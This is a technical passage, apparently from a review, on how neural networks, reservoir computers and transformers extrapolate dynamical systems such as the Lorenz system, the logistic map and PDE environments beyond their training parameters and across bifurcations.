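CoDA becomes expensive for large networks, because its matrix W needs a full extra copy of the network's weights for every entry in the context. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, address this for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over space as well as time. Their method, GEPS, adapts each layer's weight matrix W as follows:

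Wₑ = W + A diag(cₑ) B

A and B are thin matrices that all environments share, and diag(cₑ) is the diagonal matrix of the context's entries. For a layer with 100 × 100 weights and a context of two numbers, A and B have 200 entries each, while CoDA would need 20,000 extra numbers. Every layer uses the same context. GEPS trains the shared weights and contexts together, without an inner loop, and adaptation starts from the average of the training contexts.

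The table gives relative errors on new environments after adaptation to one recording. The systems are a driven and damped pendulum, the Gray–Scott model, the Burgers equation (which produces shock waves), and the Kolmogorov flow (a turbulent flow in two dimensions).

| Method | Pendulum | Gray–Scott | Burgers | Kolmogorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADS | 0.511 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.918 |
| CAVIA | 0.918 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.848 |
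| CoDA | 0.662 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.634 |
| GEPS | 0.508 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.510 |

GEPS did best on all four systems, but LEADS nearly matched it on the pendulum, and the Gray–Scott errors varied a lot between runs. LEADS also beat CoDA on the pendulum and on Burgers, whereas CoDA did better in the predator–prey tests.

New environments were usually much harder here than training environments, unlike in most of the NCF comparisons. On Burgers, GEPS had a relative error of 0.0026 on the training environments, 20 times lower than on the new ones. On the pendulum and the Kolmogorov flow, its errors on new environments were about half the size of the signal. Good adaptation methods can therefore still predict badly on new environments, and the small gaps between training and new environments in the NCF results are partly due to easy test values.

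GEPS's advantage over CoDA grew with the size of the problem. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues trained both methods on 1,200 environments from an equation with several varying terms, using eight context entries. GEPS needed 4 million weights to CoDA's 35 million, and its error on ten new environments was about half of CoDA's. Even with 1,200 training environments, GEPS's error was still 11 times as high on the new environments as on the training ones.

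They also tested whether a network needs a context when it sees several past states, from which it could infer the coefficients. With ten past states of the Burgers equation, a network without a context had an error of 0.032 on the training environments and 0.063 on new ones. GEPS, with the same past states, had errors of 0.006 and 0.009. Past states therefore helped the context-free network but did not replace adaptation.

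Adding known physics to GEPS did not consistently reduce its error on new environments. In the hybrid version, a numerical solver handles the known part of the equation and the network learns the rest. On the pendulum, the hybrid cut the error from 0.208 to 0.080 on training environments but only from 0.508 to 0.460 on new ones. On the Burgers equation, it was worse than the purely learned model on both training and new environments.

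## Predicting Lorenz chaos from two non-chaotic parameter values

To test whether a model can predict a regime that is absent from its training data, researchers often use the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here σ and β stay at 10 and 8/3, and ρ, which measures the strength of the heating, varies. For ρ above 1, the system has two fixed points (states in which nothing changes) at x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)) and z = ρ − 1. At ρ = 23, a trajectory eventually spirals into one of them. At ρ = 28, both fixed points repel nearby trajectories. The state circles one of them a few times, then the other, and keeps switching between them forever in a pattern that looks random. The chaotic attractor is shaped like a butterfly, with a fixed point in the middle of each wing.

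The fixed points lose their stability at ρ ≈ 24.74. The chaotic attractor appears at a slightly lower value, about 24.06, so between these values the starting state determines whether a trajectory settles at a fixed point. Raising ρ from 24 to 25 changes the equations only by adding x to one of the three rates.

### A reservoir with a control input

Kim, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Modify Chaotic Memories by Example*, were the first to extrapolate this system with a reservoir computer. (They are not the group behind the sine-wave experiments.) Their reservoir follows the equation

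(1/γ) dr/dt = −r + g(Ar + Bx + Cc + d)

where r lists the activity of the reservoir's units, x is the state of the Lorenz system and c is a control number that the experimenter sets. The matrices A, B and C and the offsets d stay fixed, g is a nonlinear function applied to each unit, and γ sets the speed.

For training, the experimenter feeds a recording of x into the reservoir and stores the resulting activity r. Linear regression then finds the readout matrix W for which Wr is closest to x. To make predictions, the experimenter replaces the input x with the reservoir's own output Wr, so that the reservoir runs in closed loop.

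The control c is a context supplied to the reservoir. It mainly gives each unit a constant push and changes how strongly the units respond to one another. The same readout therefore produces a different closed-loop system for each value of c.

Kim and colleagues trained a reservoir on four trajectories. Two came from ρ = 23, one settling on each fixed point, and had c = 0. The other two came from ρ = 24 and had c = 1. When they raised c gradually from 0 to 5 in closed loop, the predicted trajectory first settled and then began to trace the butterfly. If each unit of c stands for one unit of ρ, c = 5 corresponds to ρ = 28. In a second experiment, the four training trajectories came from ρ = 21, 22, 23 and 24 and all settled on the same fixed point. The reservoir again produced both wings at higher c.

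To explain this, they looked at the growth rate of small disturbances around a fixed point, which is stable when the rate is negative. In the trained reservoir, the rate rose smoothly from negative to positive as c went from 0 to 3. In the true equations, the rate is about −0.054 at ρ = 23 and −0.023 at ρ = 24. A straight line through these points reaches zero at ρ = 24.72, close to the true value of 24.74, which shows why two values of ρ can be enough.

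This explains the loss of stability but not the shape of the attractor that follows. Kim and colleagues also could not say in advance which reservoirs would succeed or how far apart the training values should be. The method does work elsewhere in the Lorenz system. Köglmayr and Räth (2023) mention in *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems* that the same group used four training samples and 1.2 million data points to extrapolate a series of period doublings, in which a cycle takes twice as long to repeat, near ρ = 100.

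A new attractor is weak evidence of generalisation by itself, because reservoirs can easily produce new behaviour. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes a one-variable reservoir that learned one orbit of period three. Changing its readout strength afterwards produced orbits of every period, and chaos. The predicted attractor therefore has to be compared with the real one at the matching parameter value.

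### Why there is a readout for every parameter value

Chen and Inubushi make this comparison and also offer a theory based on generalised synchronisation. When a system drives a suitable reservoir for long enough, the reservoir's starting state stops mattering and its activity becomes a function of the system's state, r = s(x). If different states x always give different activities r, this function has an inverse that recovers x from r, and that inverse is the ideal readout. In closed loop with its ideal readout, the reservoir reproduces the system's dynamics exactly, though in different coordinates.

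A reservoir with one unit is enough to see how this works. Let the system be xₙ₊₁ = μxₙ, which dies out for μ between 0 and 1 and grows for μ above 1. Let the reservoir be rₙ₊₁ = 0.5rₙ + xₙ. For μ above 0.5, r approaches x/(μ − 0.5), so the ideal readout multiplies r by μ − 0.5. Closing the loop gives

rₙ₊₁ = 0.5rₙ + (μ − 0.5)rₙ = μrₙ

which is the system's own rule. The ideal readouts for μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9 are 0.3 and 0.4. Both of these systems die out, but continuing the sequence to 0.6 gives the readout for μ = 1.1, where the system grows.

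Chen and Inubushi do the same with the Lorenz system. They train one readout at ρ = 23 and another at ρ = 24, using the same reservoir and the same kind of settling trajectories as Kim and colleagues, and combine them:

W_θ = (1 − θ)W₂₃ + θW₂₄

Setting θ to 0 or 1 gives one of the trained readouts. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between them, and values above 1 extrapolate. θ = 2 corresponds to ρ = 25, and θ = 5 to ρ = 28. In the one-unit example, θ = 3 gives −2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.6.

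This method needs no control input, which is useful when the reservoir is a physical device whose internal dynamics are hard to alter. Each trained readout also remains the best fit at its own value of ρ, whereas the single readout of Kim and colleagues is a compromise between the two values.

### How quickly the error grows

In the one-unit example, the ideal readout changes along a straight line as μ changes, so the combination is exact at any distance. Normally the ideal readout follows a curve, and the trained readouts are imperfect. Chen and Inubushi prove that the error of the combined readout is at most

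|1 − θ|ε_a + |θ|ε_b + (C/2)h²|θ(θ − 1)|

Here ε_a and ε_b are the largest errors of the two trained readouts, and h is the distance between the training values, which is 1 for ρ = 23 and 24. C is the largest second derivative of the ideal readout with respect to the parameter, so it measures how sharply the readout curves. The proof assumes that the reservoir synchronises at every parameter value in the range and that the ideal readout varies smoothly.

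The last term is the error from extrapolating a curve with a straight line. For example, the x-coordinate of the positive fixed point is 7.659 at ρ = 23 and 7.832 at ρ = 24. A straight line through these points gives 8.004 at ρ = 25, where the true value is 8, and 8.520 at ρ = 28, where the true value is 8.485. The errors are 0.004 and 0.035. For this curve C is about 0.004, so the formula gives upper bounds of 0.004 and 0.040.

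Inside the training range, the curvature term is at most 0.125Ch², and the error from the two trained readouts is no larger than that of the worse one. Outside the range, both grow. The table lists both terms when each readout has error ε, along with the difference Chen and Inubushi measured between the predicted and true attractors.

| ρ | θ | Curvature term | Error from trained readouts | Measured divergence (10⁻⁵) |
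|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 Ch² | 3ε | 6.05 |
| 26 | 3 | 3 Ch² | 5ε | 45.6 |
| 27 | 4 | 6 Ch² | 7ε | 51.8 |
| 28 | 5 | 10 Ch² | 9ε | 154 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of x in a long predicted trajectory and in a long true one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Two true trajectories at the same ρ, started from different states, had a divergence of 7.09 × 10⁻⁵ because of the limited sample, so the prediction at ρ = 25 was as close as one could measure. At ρ = 28 the divergence was about 22 times this reference value, though the two distributions still looked very similar when plotted. For each ρ, the best match among the tested values of θ was at θ = ρ − 23, the relation assumed in the theory.

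These results are stronger evidence than a visual comparison, and Chen and Inubushi used no data from above ρ = 24 to train the readouts or tune the settings. But the divergence compares only the distribution of x, so it would not detect an error in the order in which the trajectory visits the wings.

The bound also helps in choosing how far apart the training values should be. For extrapolating to ρ = 25 from 23 and 24, the curvature term is C and the readout-error term is 3ε. Training at 23.5 and 24 reduces the curvature term to 0.75C but raises the readout-error term to 5ε, because a short baseline magnifies readout errors. Training at 22 and 24 gives 1.5C and 2ε. The best spacing depends on C and ε, which are unknown for an unfamiliar system, so the bound describes how the error can grow but not how large it is.

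### The argument from analytic functions

Chen and Inubushi suggest a deeper reason why extrapolation might work, based on the identity theorem for analytic functions. An analytic function equals a power series around each point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. The theorem states that if such a function is zero throughout an interval, however short, it is zero everywhere on its connected domain. So if the readout's error depended analytically on θ and was exactly zero on some interval of θ, it would also be zero outside that interval, even past a bifurcation.

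They call the relevance of this argument conjectural because its conditions differ greatly from those of the experiments. The training data come from two values of ρ, not an interval, and a function such as sin(πθ) can be zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 without being zero between them. The errors are also small rather than zero. An error of 10⁻⁶ × θ²⁰ never exceeds one millionth between 0 and 1, but it is about 1 at θ = 2 and 95 million at θ = 5. The theorem makes successful extrapolation less surprising, but it does not guarantee success for a model trained on finite data.

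### States that must exist

Chen and Inubushi also tested their method on dx/dt = ρx − x³, training at ρ = −0.1 and −0.07, where every trajectory settles at zero. For ρ > 0, the combined readout correctly made zero unstable and produced a new stable state on each side of it. The new states appear because x moves away from zero when it is near zero and back towards zero when it is far from it, so its direction must reverse somewhere in between on each side.

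Huh, Jeong and Alam (2025), in *Context-Informed Neural ODEs Unexpectedly Identify Broken Symmetries*, apply this kind of reasoning to systems with two variables. Their model is a neural ODE, a network that learns a system's rates of change, with a context vector that changes the weights as in CoDA. The system behaves like a ball rolling without friction in a valley. The valley has a single lowest point when the parameter μ is negative, and a hump in the middle with a dip on each side when μ is positive. The valley is still symmetric when μ is positive, but a ball with little energy stays in one of the dips, so its motion is not symmetric. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

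Huh and colleagues trained the model only on small swings around the centre at negative μ. At μ = 0.1 and 0.5, the model predicted both dips, though it had no data from either. At μ = 1.5, it predicted the hump but not the dips.

Their explanation uses the Poincaré index, which counts the full turns the direction of motion makes along one loop around a fixed point. The index is +1 for a centre, which trajectories circle, and −1 for a saddle, which trajectories approach along one line and leave along another. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the indices of all the fixed points inside a closed orbit in the plane add up to +1. In the training data, the pull towards the centre weakens as μ rises, and the model continues this trend until the centre becomes a saddle. If the large orbits around it remain closed, the indices of the other fixed points inside them must add up to +2, most simply from two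 centres.

The theorem does not fix the positions of the two centres, and it stops applying when the large orbits no longer close, which happened in the model once μ exceeded about 1. Huh and colleagues also show that a model can hallucinate a double well where the system has none, because it gets the overall arrangement of trajectories wrong. When they added a training penalty that pushed the total index towards its known value, the model learned faster and predicted better on equations for ferroelectric materials. This two-dimensional argument does not apply directly to the Lorenz system, which has three variables and whose chaotic trajectories never close.

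### Neural differential equations with the parameter as an input

van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations*, gave a neural ODE the parameter as an extra input. For the Lorenz system, they trained on two trajectories at each of eight values of ρ, all non-chaotic. The model became chaotic at close to the right value of ρ, but its chaotic trajectories did not match the true ones exactly. Below the training range, where the system only settles, it placed the fixed points slightly wrong.

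They also extrapolated in the opposite direction, from chaotic to periodic behaviour, using the Rössler system, another textbook example of chaos. They trained at ten values of its parameter c between 4.5 and 5.5. At lower c, the model correctly predicted repeating cycles and the period doublings that separate them, but it slightly misplaced the doublings and added one near c = 3.35 that the real system does not have.

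Their third system, a predator–prey model with harvesting, shows how much depends on the regimes in the training data. As the harvesting parameter rises, the populations first coexist steadily, then cycle, then die out. Van Tegelen and colleagues trained each model from five random starting points:

| Training data | Prediction for the unseen regimes |
|---|---|
| Steady and cycling | All five models predicted the collapse |
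| Cycling only | The best models predicted both the steady state and the collapse, and others failed |
| Steady only | All five predicted cycles, and none predicted the collapse |

The steady state loses its stability in a local bifurcation, which shows in the behaviour near that state. The collapse is a global bifurcation, which depends on how trajectories connect distant parts of the state space. Here it involves two saddles with no predators, and van Tegelen and colleagues suggest that the steady-state recordings contained too little information about these saddles. Even the successful models used a penalty that kept a population of zero from growing.

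### Forecasts outside the training range

Göbel and Cheng compare PHLieNet, the hypernetwork that blends stored vectors, with their own method, JEPAWG. They first train one forecasting network on all parameter values, then fine-tune a copy of it at each of 800 values of ρ between 10 and 35. JEPAWG learns how the weights of these copies vary with ρ, and can then generate weights for a new ρ.

JEPAWG's forecasts stayed accurate for 20.2 time units on average at unseen values inside the range, but for only 2.0 between ρ = 36 and 40. PHLieNet's results were almost identical, at 20.2 and 2.0. The system is chaotic above the range, where small errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.9 time units, an interval called the Lyapunov time. Forecasts there therefore failed after two to three Lyapunov times.

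Extrapolation accounts for only part of the drop from 20.2 to 2.0, because three fifths of the training range lies below ρ = 24.74, where trajectories settle and are easier to forecast. The drop is also compatible with Chen and Inubushi's results. They compared long-run statistics, which a model can get right even after its forecast has drifted from the true trajectory, while Göbel and Cheng measured how long a forecast follows one trajectory. JEPAWG's forecasts above the training range always stayed within 1.5 times the extent of the true trajectories, though this is a much looser test than comparing distributions.

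Between ρ = 5 and 9, below the training range, the Lorenz system settles to a fixed point, so chaos cannot explain forecast errors there. JEPAWG's forecasts stayed accurate for only 3.6 time units, compared with 15.5 for PHLieNet. JEPAWG continues the trend of the weights, which moved the fixed points to the wrong place or removed them. PHLieNet reuses the network for the nearest training value and so keeps the fixed points. Continuing the trend worked much better in the Rössler system, where a cycle keeps shrinking below the training range. There JEPAWG's forecasts stayed accurate for 42.7 time units and PHLieNet's for 7.0.

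*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) identifies a likely cause of such failures. In a real system, a parameter usually affects only a few of the rates of change, as ρ does in the Lorenz equations, but in a learned model it tends to affect all of them. Correcting this mismatch, and another in how the geometry of the state space changes with the parameter, improved predictions beyond tipping points.

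### Unseen parameters and unseen states

A test can also be new at familiar parameter values if the system starts in a part of the state space that the training trajectories never visited. For example, a marble in a valley with two dips settles at the bottom of one or the other, depending on where it starts. Each resting point is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. A model given recordings from only one basin may have no information about the other. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) proves that if a model has no attractor in an unobserved basin and sends every trajectory there to a familiar attractor, one measure of its error grows in proportion to the size of that basin.

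Reservoirs can avoid this failure. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, trained a 75-unit reservoir on ten trajectories of a damped oscillator with two resting points, at about ±3.16. All ten trajectories ended at the same resting point, but the reservoir also found the other one and usually predicted correctly which of the two a new trajectory would reach. This worked when the training trajectories' starting positions and velocities ranged up to 10 from the origin. When they ranged only up to 4, the reservoir missed the second resting point and produced a false one near 1.11.

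A harder problem is predicting which of three magnets a pendulum will end at. A reservoir trained on trajectories ending at one magnet predicted the right magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet.

Extrapolating the Lorenz system from ρ = 23 and 24 involves both kinds of novelty, because the value of ρ is new and the chaotic attractor may reach states that the settling trajectories never visited. The unvisited states are most obvious in Kim and colleagues' second experiment, where every training trajectory settled on the same wing. They also matter for Chen and Inubushi's bound, because ε_a and ε_b measure the worst error over all the reservoir states that the chaotic system might need, including those that did not occur in training. A readout can therefore fit the training data almost perfectly and still have a large ε.

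How the trajectories settle therefore probably matters as much as the values of ρ. A recording that starts far from a fixed point and spirals in slowly covers many states, while one that begins almost at rest covers hardly any. Göbel and Cheng's networks provide some support for this, as their weights changed fastest near ρ = 24.5, although the Lorenz equations change at a constant rate as ρ rises. Göbel and Cheng's explanation is that the data constrain the weights only where the trajectories lie, and around that value the trajectories switch from the fixed points to the whole butterfly-shaped attractor.

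## A transformer trained on the logistic map below its first bifurcation

A predicted Lorenz attractor is hard to compare with the real one, because both are tangled curves in three dimensions. The logistic map has a single variable, and mathematicians know to many decimal places where its behaviour changes, so one can check an extrapolation one bifurcation at a time. The map computes each state from the previous one:

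xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Biologists use the logistic map as a simple model of an animal population. The variable x is the population as a fraction of the maximum the habitat could hold, and r sets how fast the population grows. For r up to 4, x stays between 0 and 1.

At r = 2.8, a population that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.7, 0.588, 0.678, 0.611 and 0.666 as it approaches a fixed point at 0.643. At r = 3.2, a population with the same start goes to 0.8, 0.512, 0.800, 0.513 and 0.799, and keeps alternating between the last two values.

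The logistic map has a fixed point at 1 − 1/r, where its curve has slope 2 − r. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by that slope. At r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so the deviation switches sides and shrinks by a fifth at each step. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so the deviation grows until the state settles into a two-step cycle. The behaviour changes at r = 3, where the slope is −1.

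The two-step cycle loses stability in the same way at r = 3.4495 and gives way to a four-step cycle, which gives way to an eight-step cycle at r = 3.5441. The doublings get closer together and have all happened by r ≈ 3.57. Beyond that, the map is mostly chaotic, with narrow windows of regular cycles. The widest window starts near r = 3.828 with a three-step cycle.

The first two gaps between doublings are 0.4495 and 0.0946 wide, a ratio of 4.75. The next ratio is 4.66, and the ratios tend to 4.6692. This limit is called the Feigenbaum constant, after the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum. He discovered in the 1970s that the ratios tend to the same limit for every map with a single quadratic peak, although the doublings fall at different parameter values.

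### Training on r between 2 and 3

In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, researchers trained a transformer with two layers and 8,304 weights on the logistic map. The first token in each input sequence holds the parameter r, and each later token holds one state. They drew r uniformly from 2 to 3 and the starting state from 0.01 to 0.99, and trained the network to predict the next state from the true earlier ones. The sequences averaged five or six steps. After 20,000 updates, they froze the weights and ran the network in closed loop for values of r up to 4.

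The network receives r directly, so any error at a new r is a failure to condition on it correctly. The task is also easier than it sounds because the random starting states cover almost the whole range of x, so only the parameter is unfamiliar at r = 3.9. The parameter multiplies a fixed curve, x(1 − x), so the curve for r = 3.5 is 1.4 times the curve for r = 2.5. A network that learned the fixed curve and the multiplication would be right at every r.

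The outputs have to leave the training range, because the curve peaks at r/4, which is 0.75 at r = 3 and 1 at r = 4. This network lacks the final normalisation step that capped the outputs of Naim and colleagues' transformers.

### Seven doublings in slightly wrong places

The researchers first scanned r for the network's doublings without using the known values. They then solved for the exact r at which each of the network's cycles loses stability, where the slopes at the cycle's points multiply to −1. The results below come from one of three training runs. Each ratio divides the gap before a doubling by the gap after it.

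| New period | True map: r | Transformer: r | True map: ratio | Transformer: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0000 | 2.9692 | | |
| 4 | 3.4495 | 3.3927 | 4.751 | 4.597 |
| 8 | 3.5441 | 3.4849 | 4.656 | 4.607 |
| 16 | 3.5644 | 3.5049 | 4.668 | 4.659 |
| 32 | 3.5688 | 3.5092 | 4.669 | 4.666 |
| 64 | 3.5697 | 3.5101 | 4.669 | 4.669 |
| 128 | 3.5699 | 3.5103 | | |

The last ratio is 4.66869 for the transformer and 4.66913 for the true map. The researchers computed these doublings in double precision. At single precision, which the network normally uses, the last two are too close together to resolve.

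The positions of the doublings match less well than the ratios. The first doubling comes at 2.969, inside the training range, so just below r = 3 the network oscillates even though its training sequences there settle to a fixed point. The later doublings come about 0.06 too early. At r = 3.53, for example, the true map repeats every four steps, but the network is already past the end of its cascade. In the other two runs the doublings were up to 0.020 early and up to 0.036 late, so the direction of the error depends on the random seed.

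At r = 3.9 the true map is chaotic, but the network settles into a three-step cycle, which is stable in the true map only between about r = 3.828 and 3.842. The network's period-doubling cascade occurs at lower r than the true map's and its three-step window at higher r, so it did not simply learn the true map with r shifted by a constant. At a given x, the true output increases linearly with r, while the network's output rises along a curve whose slope was off by about a fifth on average.

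The researchers also compared the states that the network and the true map visit in the long run, measuring the average distance one set of states would have to move to match the other. This distance was 0.0009 inside the training range and 0.028 above it, about thirty times as much. Two samples from the true map differ by 0.002 because they are finite. Where the true map has a regular cycle, the network had the right period in 78.5% of the tests, including the easy ones inside the training range.

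Changing the training range had more effect on the error and on where the period doublings occurred than on whether the cascade appeared. Each row gives the mean error over three runs and the position of the first doubling in one of them.

| Training range of r | First doubling (true value 3) | Long-run error above the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2.969 | 0.028 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 3.017 | 0.045 |
| 2.9 to 3 | 2.988 | 0.036 |
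| 2 to 2.5 | 2.930 | 0.097 |

At least six period doublings appeared with every training range, although one of the three runs on 2.5 to 3 showed none in the coarse scan. A range 0.1 wide did nearly as well as the full one as long as it ended at 3. Ending the range at 2.5 more than tripled the average error, even though the average includes values between 2.5 and 3, where the true map still settles on a fixed point.

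### Better one-step predictions and worse long-run behaviour

The cascade appeared early in training. The researchers found no period doublings after 2,000 updates, one after 3,000 and three after 4,000. By then the first doubling was near r = 3.32, but its position was still changing.

Between 6,000 and 10,000 updates, the one-step error above the training range fell from 1.10 × 10⁻³ to 2.41 × 10⁻⁴, so a typical prediction was off by 0.016 instead of 0.033. Meanwhile, the long-run closed-loop error nearly tripled, from 0.030 to 0.087, before falling to 0.035 by the end of training. The paper's main diagram of the cascade comes from the 10,000-update network, so a diagram can look right even when the numerical error is large.

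A network can have a low one-step error and still predict the wrong cycle, because a cycle's stability depends on the slope of the learned curve, while one-step error measures only its height. Suppose a four-step cycle is stable, with slopes that multiply to −0.9. If the network's slope is 5% too steep at each of the four points, the product becomes −1.09 and the network settles into an eight-step cycle instead. A small ripple in the curve can change the slopes that much while barely changing any one-step prediction.

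This makes it hard to know when to stop training. One can pick the best network afterwards by testing above r = 3, but someone who needed to extrapolate would have no data there.

### A polynomial that fits the map exactly

The researchers also fitted a polynomial in r and x, choosing its degree by the error inside the training range. This gave degree 3, which is enough to express the map exactly, since r x(1 − x) = rx − rx². The polynomial's long-run error above the range was 0.0021, the same as the difference between two samples of the true map. The error was 0.028 for the transformer and 0.023 for an ordinary fully connected network of about the same size.

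No polynomial exactly represents the second family, r sin(πx). The procedure chose degree 7, and the error was again 0.0022, compared with 0.034 for the transformer. A model with a suitable form can therefore use the recordings below the first doubling to predict the rest almost perfectly. The neural networks also fit the training range well, but their form does not make the output proportional to r outside it.

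### A map with a flatter peak

The researchers used the family 1 − μx⁴, whose peak is quartic, to test whether the close match with the Feigenbaum constant meant that the transformer had worked out the equation. Doubling the distance from the centre of a quartic peak makes the drop sixteen times as large, compared with four times for a quadratic peak, so the quartic peak is much flatter at the top.

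The ratio of the parameter intervals between successive period doublings depends on the shape of the map's peak. *Rigorous computer-assisted bounds on the period doubling renormalisation fixed point and eigenfunctions* (Burbanks, Osbaldestin and Thurlby, 2020) proves that for quartic peaks this ratio tends to 7.28468…, and establishes 325 digits of the constant. If a network had learned the quartic equation, the ratio in its predictions would approach that value.

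The researchers trained the same kind of transformer on μ from 0.1 to 0.4785, just below the first doubling at 0.488. They verified six doublings in the true family and one in the network, at μ = 0.499. The network's peak should have had order 4, but they measured 2.005, so the network had replaced the flat quartic peak with an approximately quadratic one.

A smooth function has a quartic peak only if its curvature at the top is exactly zero. There is no particular reason for a network fitted to data to meet that condition, so one would expect a quadratic peak by default. In any smooth one-peaked family with a quadratic peak that goes through a full period-doubling cascade, the ratios tend to 4.669. The last ratio was 4.66830 for the fully connected network and 4.66880 for the true sine family, although their doublings occurred at entirely different parameter values. So the match on the logistic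 map reflects the general shape of the learned function and does not show that the transformer identified the equation.

The missing doublings are weaker evidence than the shape of the peak, because the quartic test also extrapolates further than the logistic one. At μ = 1 the true quartic map still has a stable two-step cycle, alternating between 0 and 1, so its second doubling lies at more than twice the largest μ in training. The logistic map's whole cascade ends less than 20% above the top of its training range. The quartic network might have failed over the longer distance even with the right kind of peak.

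### Shuffled labels and blocked attention

Another control tested whether the transformer needs the correct r during training. The researchers shuffled the values of r among the sequences in each batch, so that they no longer matched. The cascade disappeared in all three runs, and the long-run error above the training range rose to 0.19.

The shuffled networks had probably learned one average curve. A network that always used r = 2.5 would settle at 0.6 whatever value it received, and its average error inside the training range would be 0.041. The three shuffled networks had average errors between 0.039 and 0.042.

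To find where r enters the calculation, the researchers then ran the network twice on the same states, with two values of r, and copied one attention layer's output from the second run into the first. In one trained network, copying the second layer's output moved the prediction more than 99.999% of the way to the second run's prediction, while copying the first layer's output moved it 0.015%. A random change of the same size only made the prediction worse. In another network, the first layer accounted for 52% of the effect and the second for 13%, so the layers through which r affects the prediction depend on the training run.

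Blocking attention to the r token in the second layer of the first network at every closed-loop step raised the network's long-run error from 0.035 to 0.606 and eliminated the doublings. Some damage was inevitable, because attention is the only way information passes between tokens in a transformer. The copying experiment is more informative, since it shows in which layer the transfer happens.

It remains unclear how the network uses r. The steps between the attention layers contain gated units, which can multiply two numbers exactly, so the network could compute x(1 − x) first and then multiply it by r. In two of the three logistic networks, r had nearly all its effect through the second layer, which is consistent with that order. But the learned response to r is curved, so the trained weights do not multiply by r exactly.

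### Lorenz and Hopf systems

The researchers also applied the method to the Lorenz system, varying both ρ and σ. They kept only parameter pairs at which a long simulation settled on a fixed point, and trained a larger transformer on the first 5.12 time units of 2,048 such trajectories. They tested the network on a grid of 625 pairs, with ρ from 10 to 50 and σ from 5 to 20, and it correctly predicted whether the state would settle at 593 of them. The true system keeps switching between the wings at 375 of the pairs, and the network reproduced this at 362.

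At ρ = 28 and σ = 10, small differences between trajectories grew at a rate of 1.04 per unit of time in the network and 0.90 in the true system. At nine other pairs of ρ and σ, the network also matched the true system on whether such differences grow or shrink. Its boundary between settling and sustained motion was typically off by about 1 in ρ, and by up to 10.7 at the lowest σ.

These figures are favourable because the researchers chose this grid, and this network out of four, after looking at results over a much wider region. They describe the result as an illustration that such extrapolation can happen. In the wider region, the true system has the simplest repeating cycle they tested for in 358 grid cells, and the network reproduced it in 9 of them. The network with the lowest one-step error of the four was also the least stable, with predictions that stayed finite in only 1,173 of 2,304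 cells.

With σ fixed at 10, the researchers trained separate networks on different ranges of ρ and tested each at ρ = 28 and 32 from four starting states, eight tests in all. The networks trained on ρ below 1 and on ρ between 1 and 13.9 never produced lasting motion between the wings, but the network trained between 13.9 and 24.06 did so in all eight tests. In that last range, a trajectory can wander chaotically between the wings for a long time before it settles, so the training data may well have included short stretches of this motion, though no lasting chaos. The network may have succeeded because of these stretches or because its training range was the closest to the test values, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

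The last system is the generalised Hopf system, in which the state circles a centre at constant speed while its distance R from the centre changes at the rate

R(μ₁ + μ₂R² − R⁴)

With μ₁ = −0.1 and μ₂ = 1, this rate is zero at R = 0.336 and R = 0.942. A state that starts within 0.336 of the centre spirals inwards, and one that starts further out ends up circling at 0.942, so the system has two attractors. The researchers trained a network only at parameter values where every trajectory spirals into the centre. In closed loop, the network produced both attractors at these values of μ₁ and μ₂, with the outer cycle at 0.948.

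All 36 predicted trajectories, from four starting states at each of nine parameter pairs, ended at the right kind of attractor, though two of the pairs lay inside the training region. The network again misplaced the boundaries between regimes. For μ₂ = 1, the centre should stop attracting nearby states at μ₁ = 0, but in the network it stopped at μ₁ = −0.056.

In the logistic, Lorenz and Hopf systems, each parameter multiplies a fixed expression, as in the predator–prey equations. The starting states in the logistic and Hopf experiments also covered almost every state the network would need later. Both features make extrapolation easier. Transformers do not always extrapolate successfully. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026), transformers trained in safe regimes never predicted a collapse, while reservoir computers did.

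### Forecasting an unfamiliar system from its own past

Training length also matters when a transformer has to infer the system from a recording. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, used 100 pairs of systems. For each pair, they trained a small transformer on one variable of one system and then had it continue recordings from the other. The transformers forecast the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines such as predicting the average.

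The error on new trajectories of the training system fell, rose as the transformer overfitted, and later fell again to below its first minimum, a pattern known as double descent. The error on the unfamiliar system also went through a double descent, but earlier. Early on, further training therefore improved forecasts for one system but worsened them for the other. Raventós and colleagues' small transformers behaved somewhat similarly when they moved towards the general solution for linear regression and then away from it.

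Bao and colleagues conclude that the transformers learn a forecasting method that also works on other systems. In their account, the transformers treat short runs of past values as a description of the current state, and estimate from the recording how often each run leads to each next value. For instance, if "4, 7" appears ten times in the recording and is followed by 9 in eight of them, the estimated chance of a 9 after "4, 7" is about 80%. The table of these chances approximates the system's transfer operator, which describes how a distribution of possible states changes over time. Consistent with this account, the error in the estimated long-run distribution shrank roughly in proportion to 1/C, where C is the number of past values. The transformers also based their predictions on longer runs when the unfamiliar system had more dimensions.

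Counting of this kind can only reproduce behaviour that appears in the recording. The logistic transformer's task is harder because it receives the value of r and must produce cycles for which it has no recording. Even with this method, the transformers still depended on their training system. Over 500 pairs, the error on the unfamiliar system rose with its statistical distance from the training system (rank correlation 0.72).

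## Predicting the collapse of a food chain and a power grid

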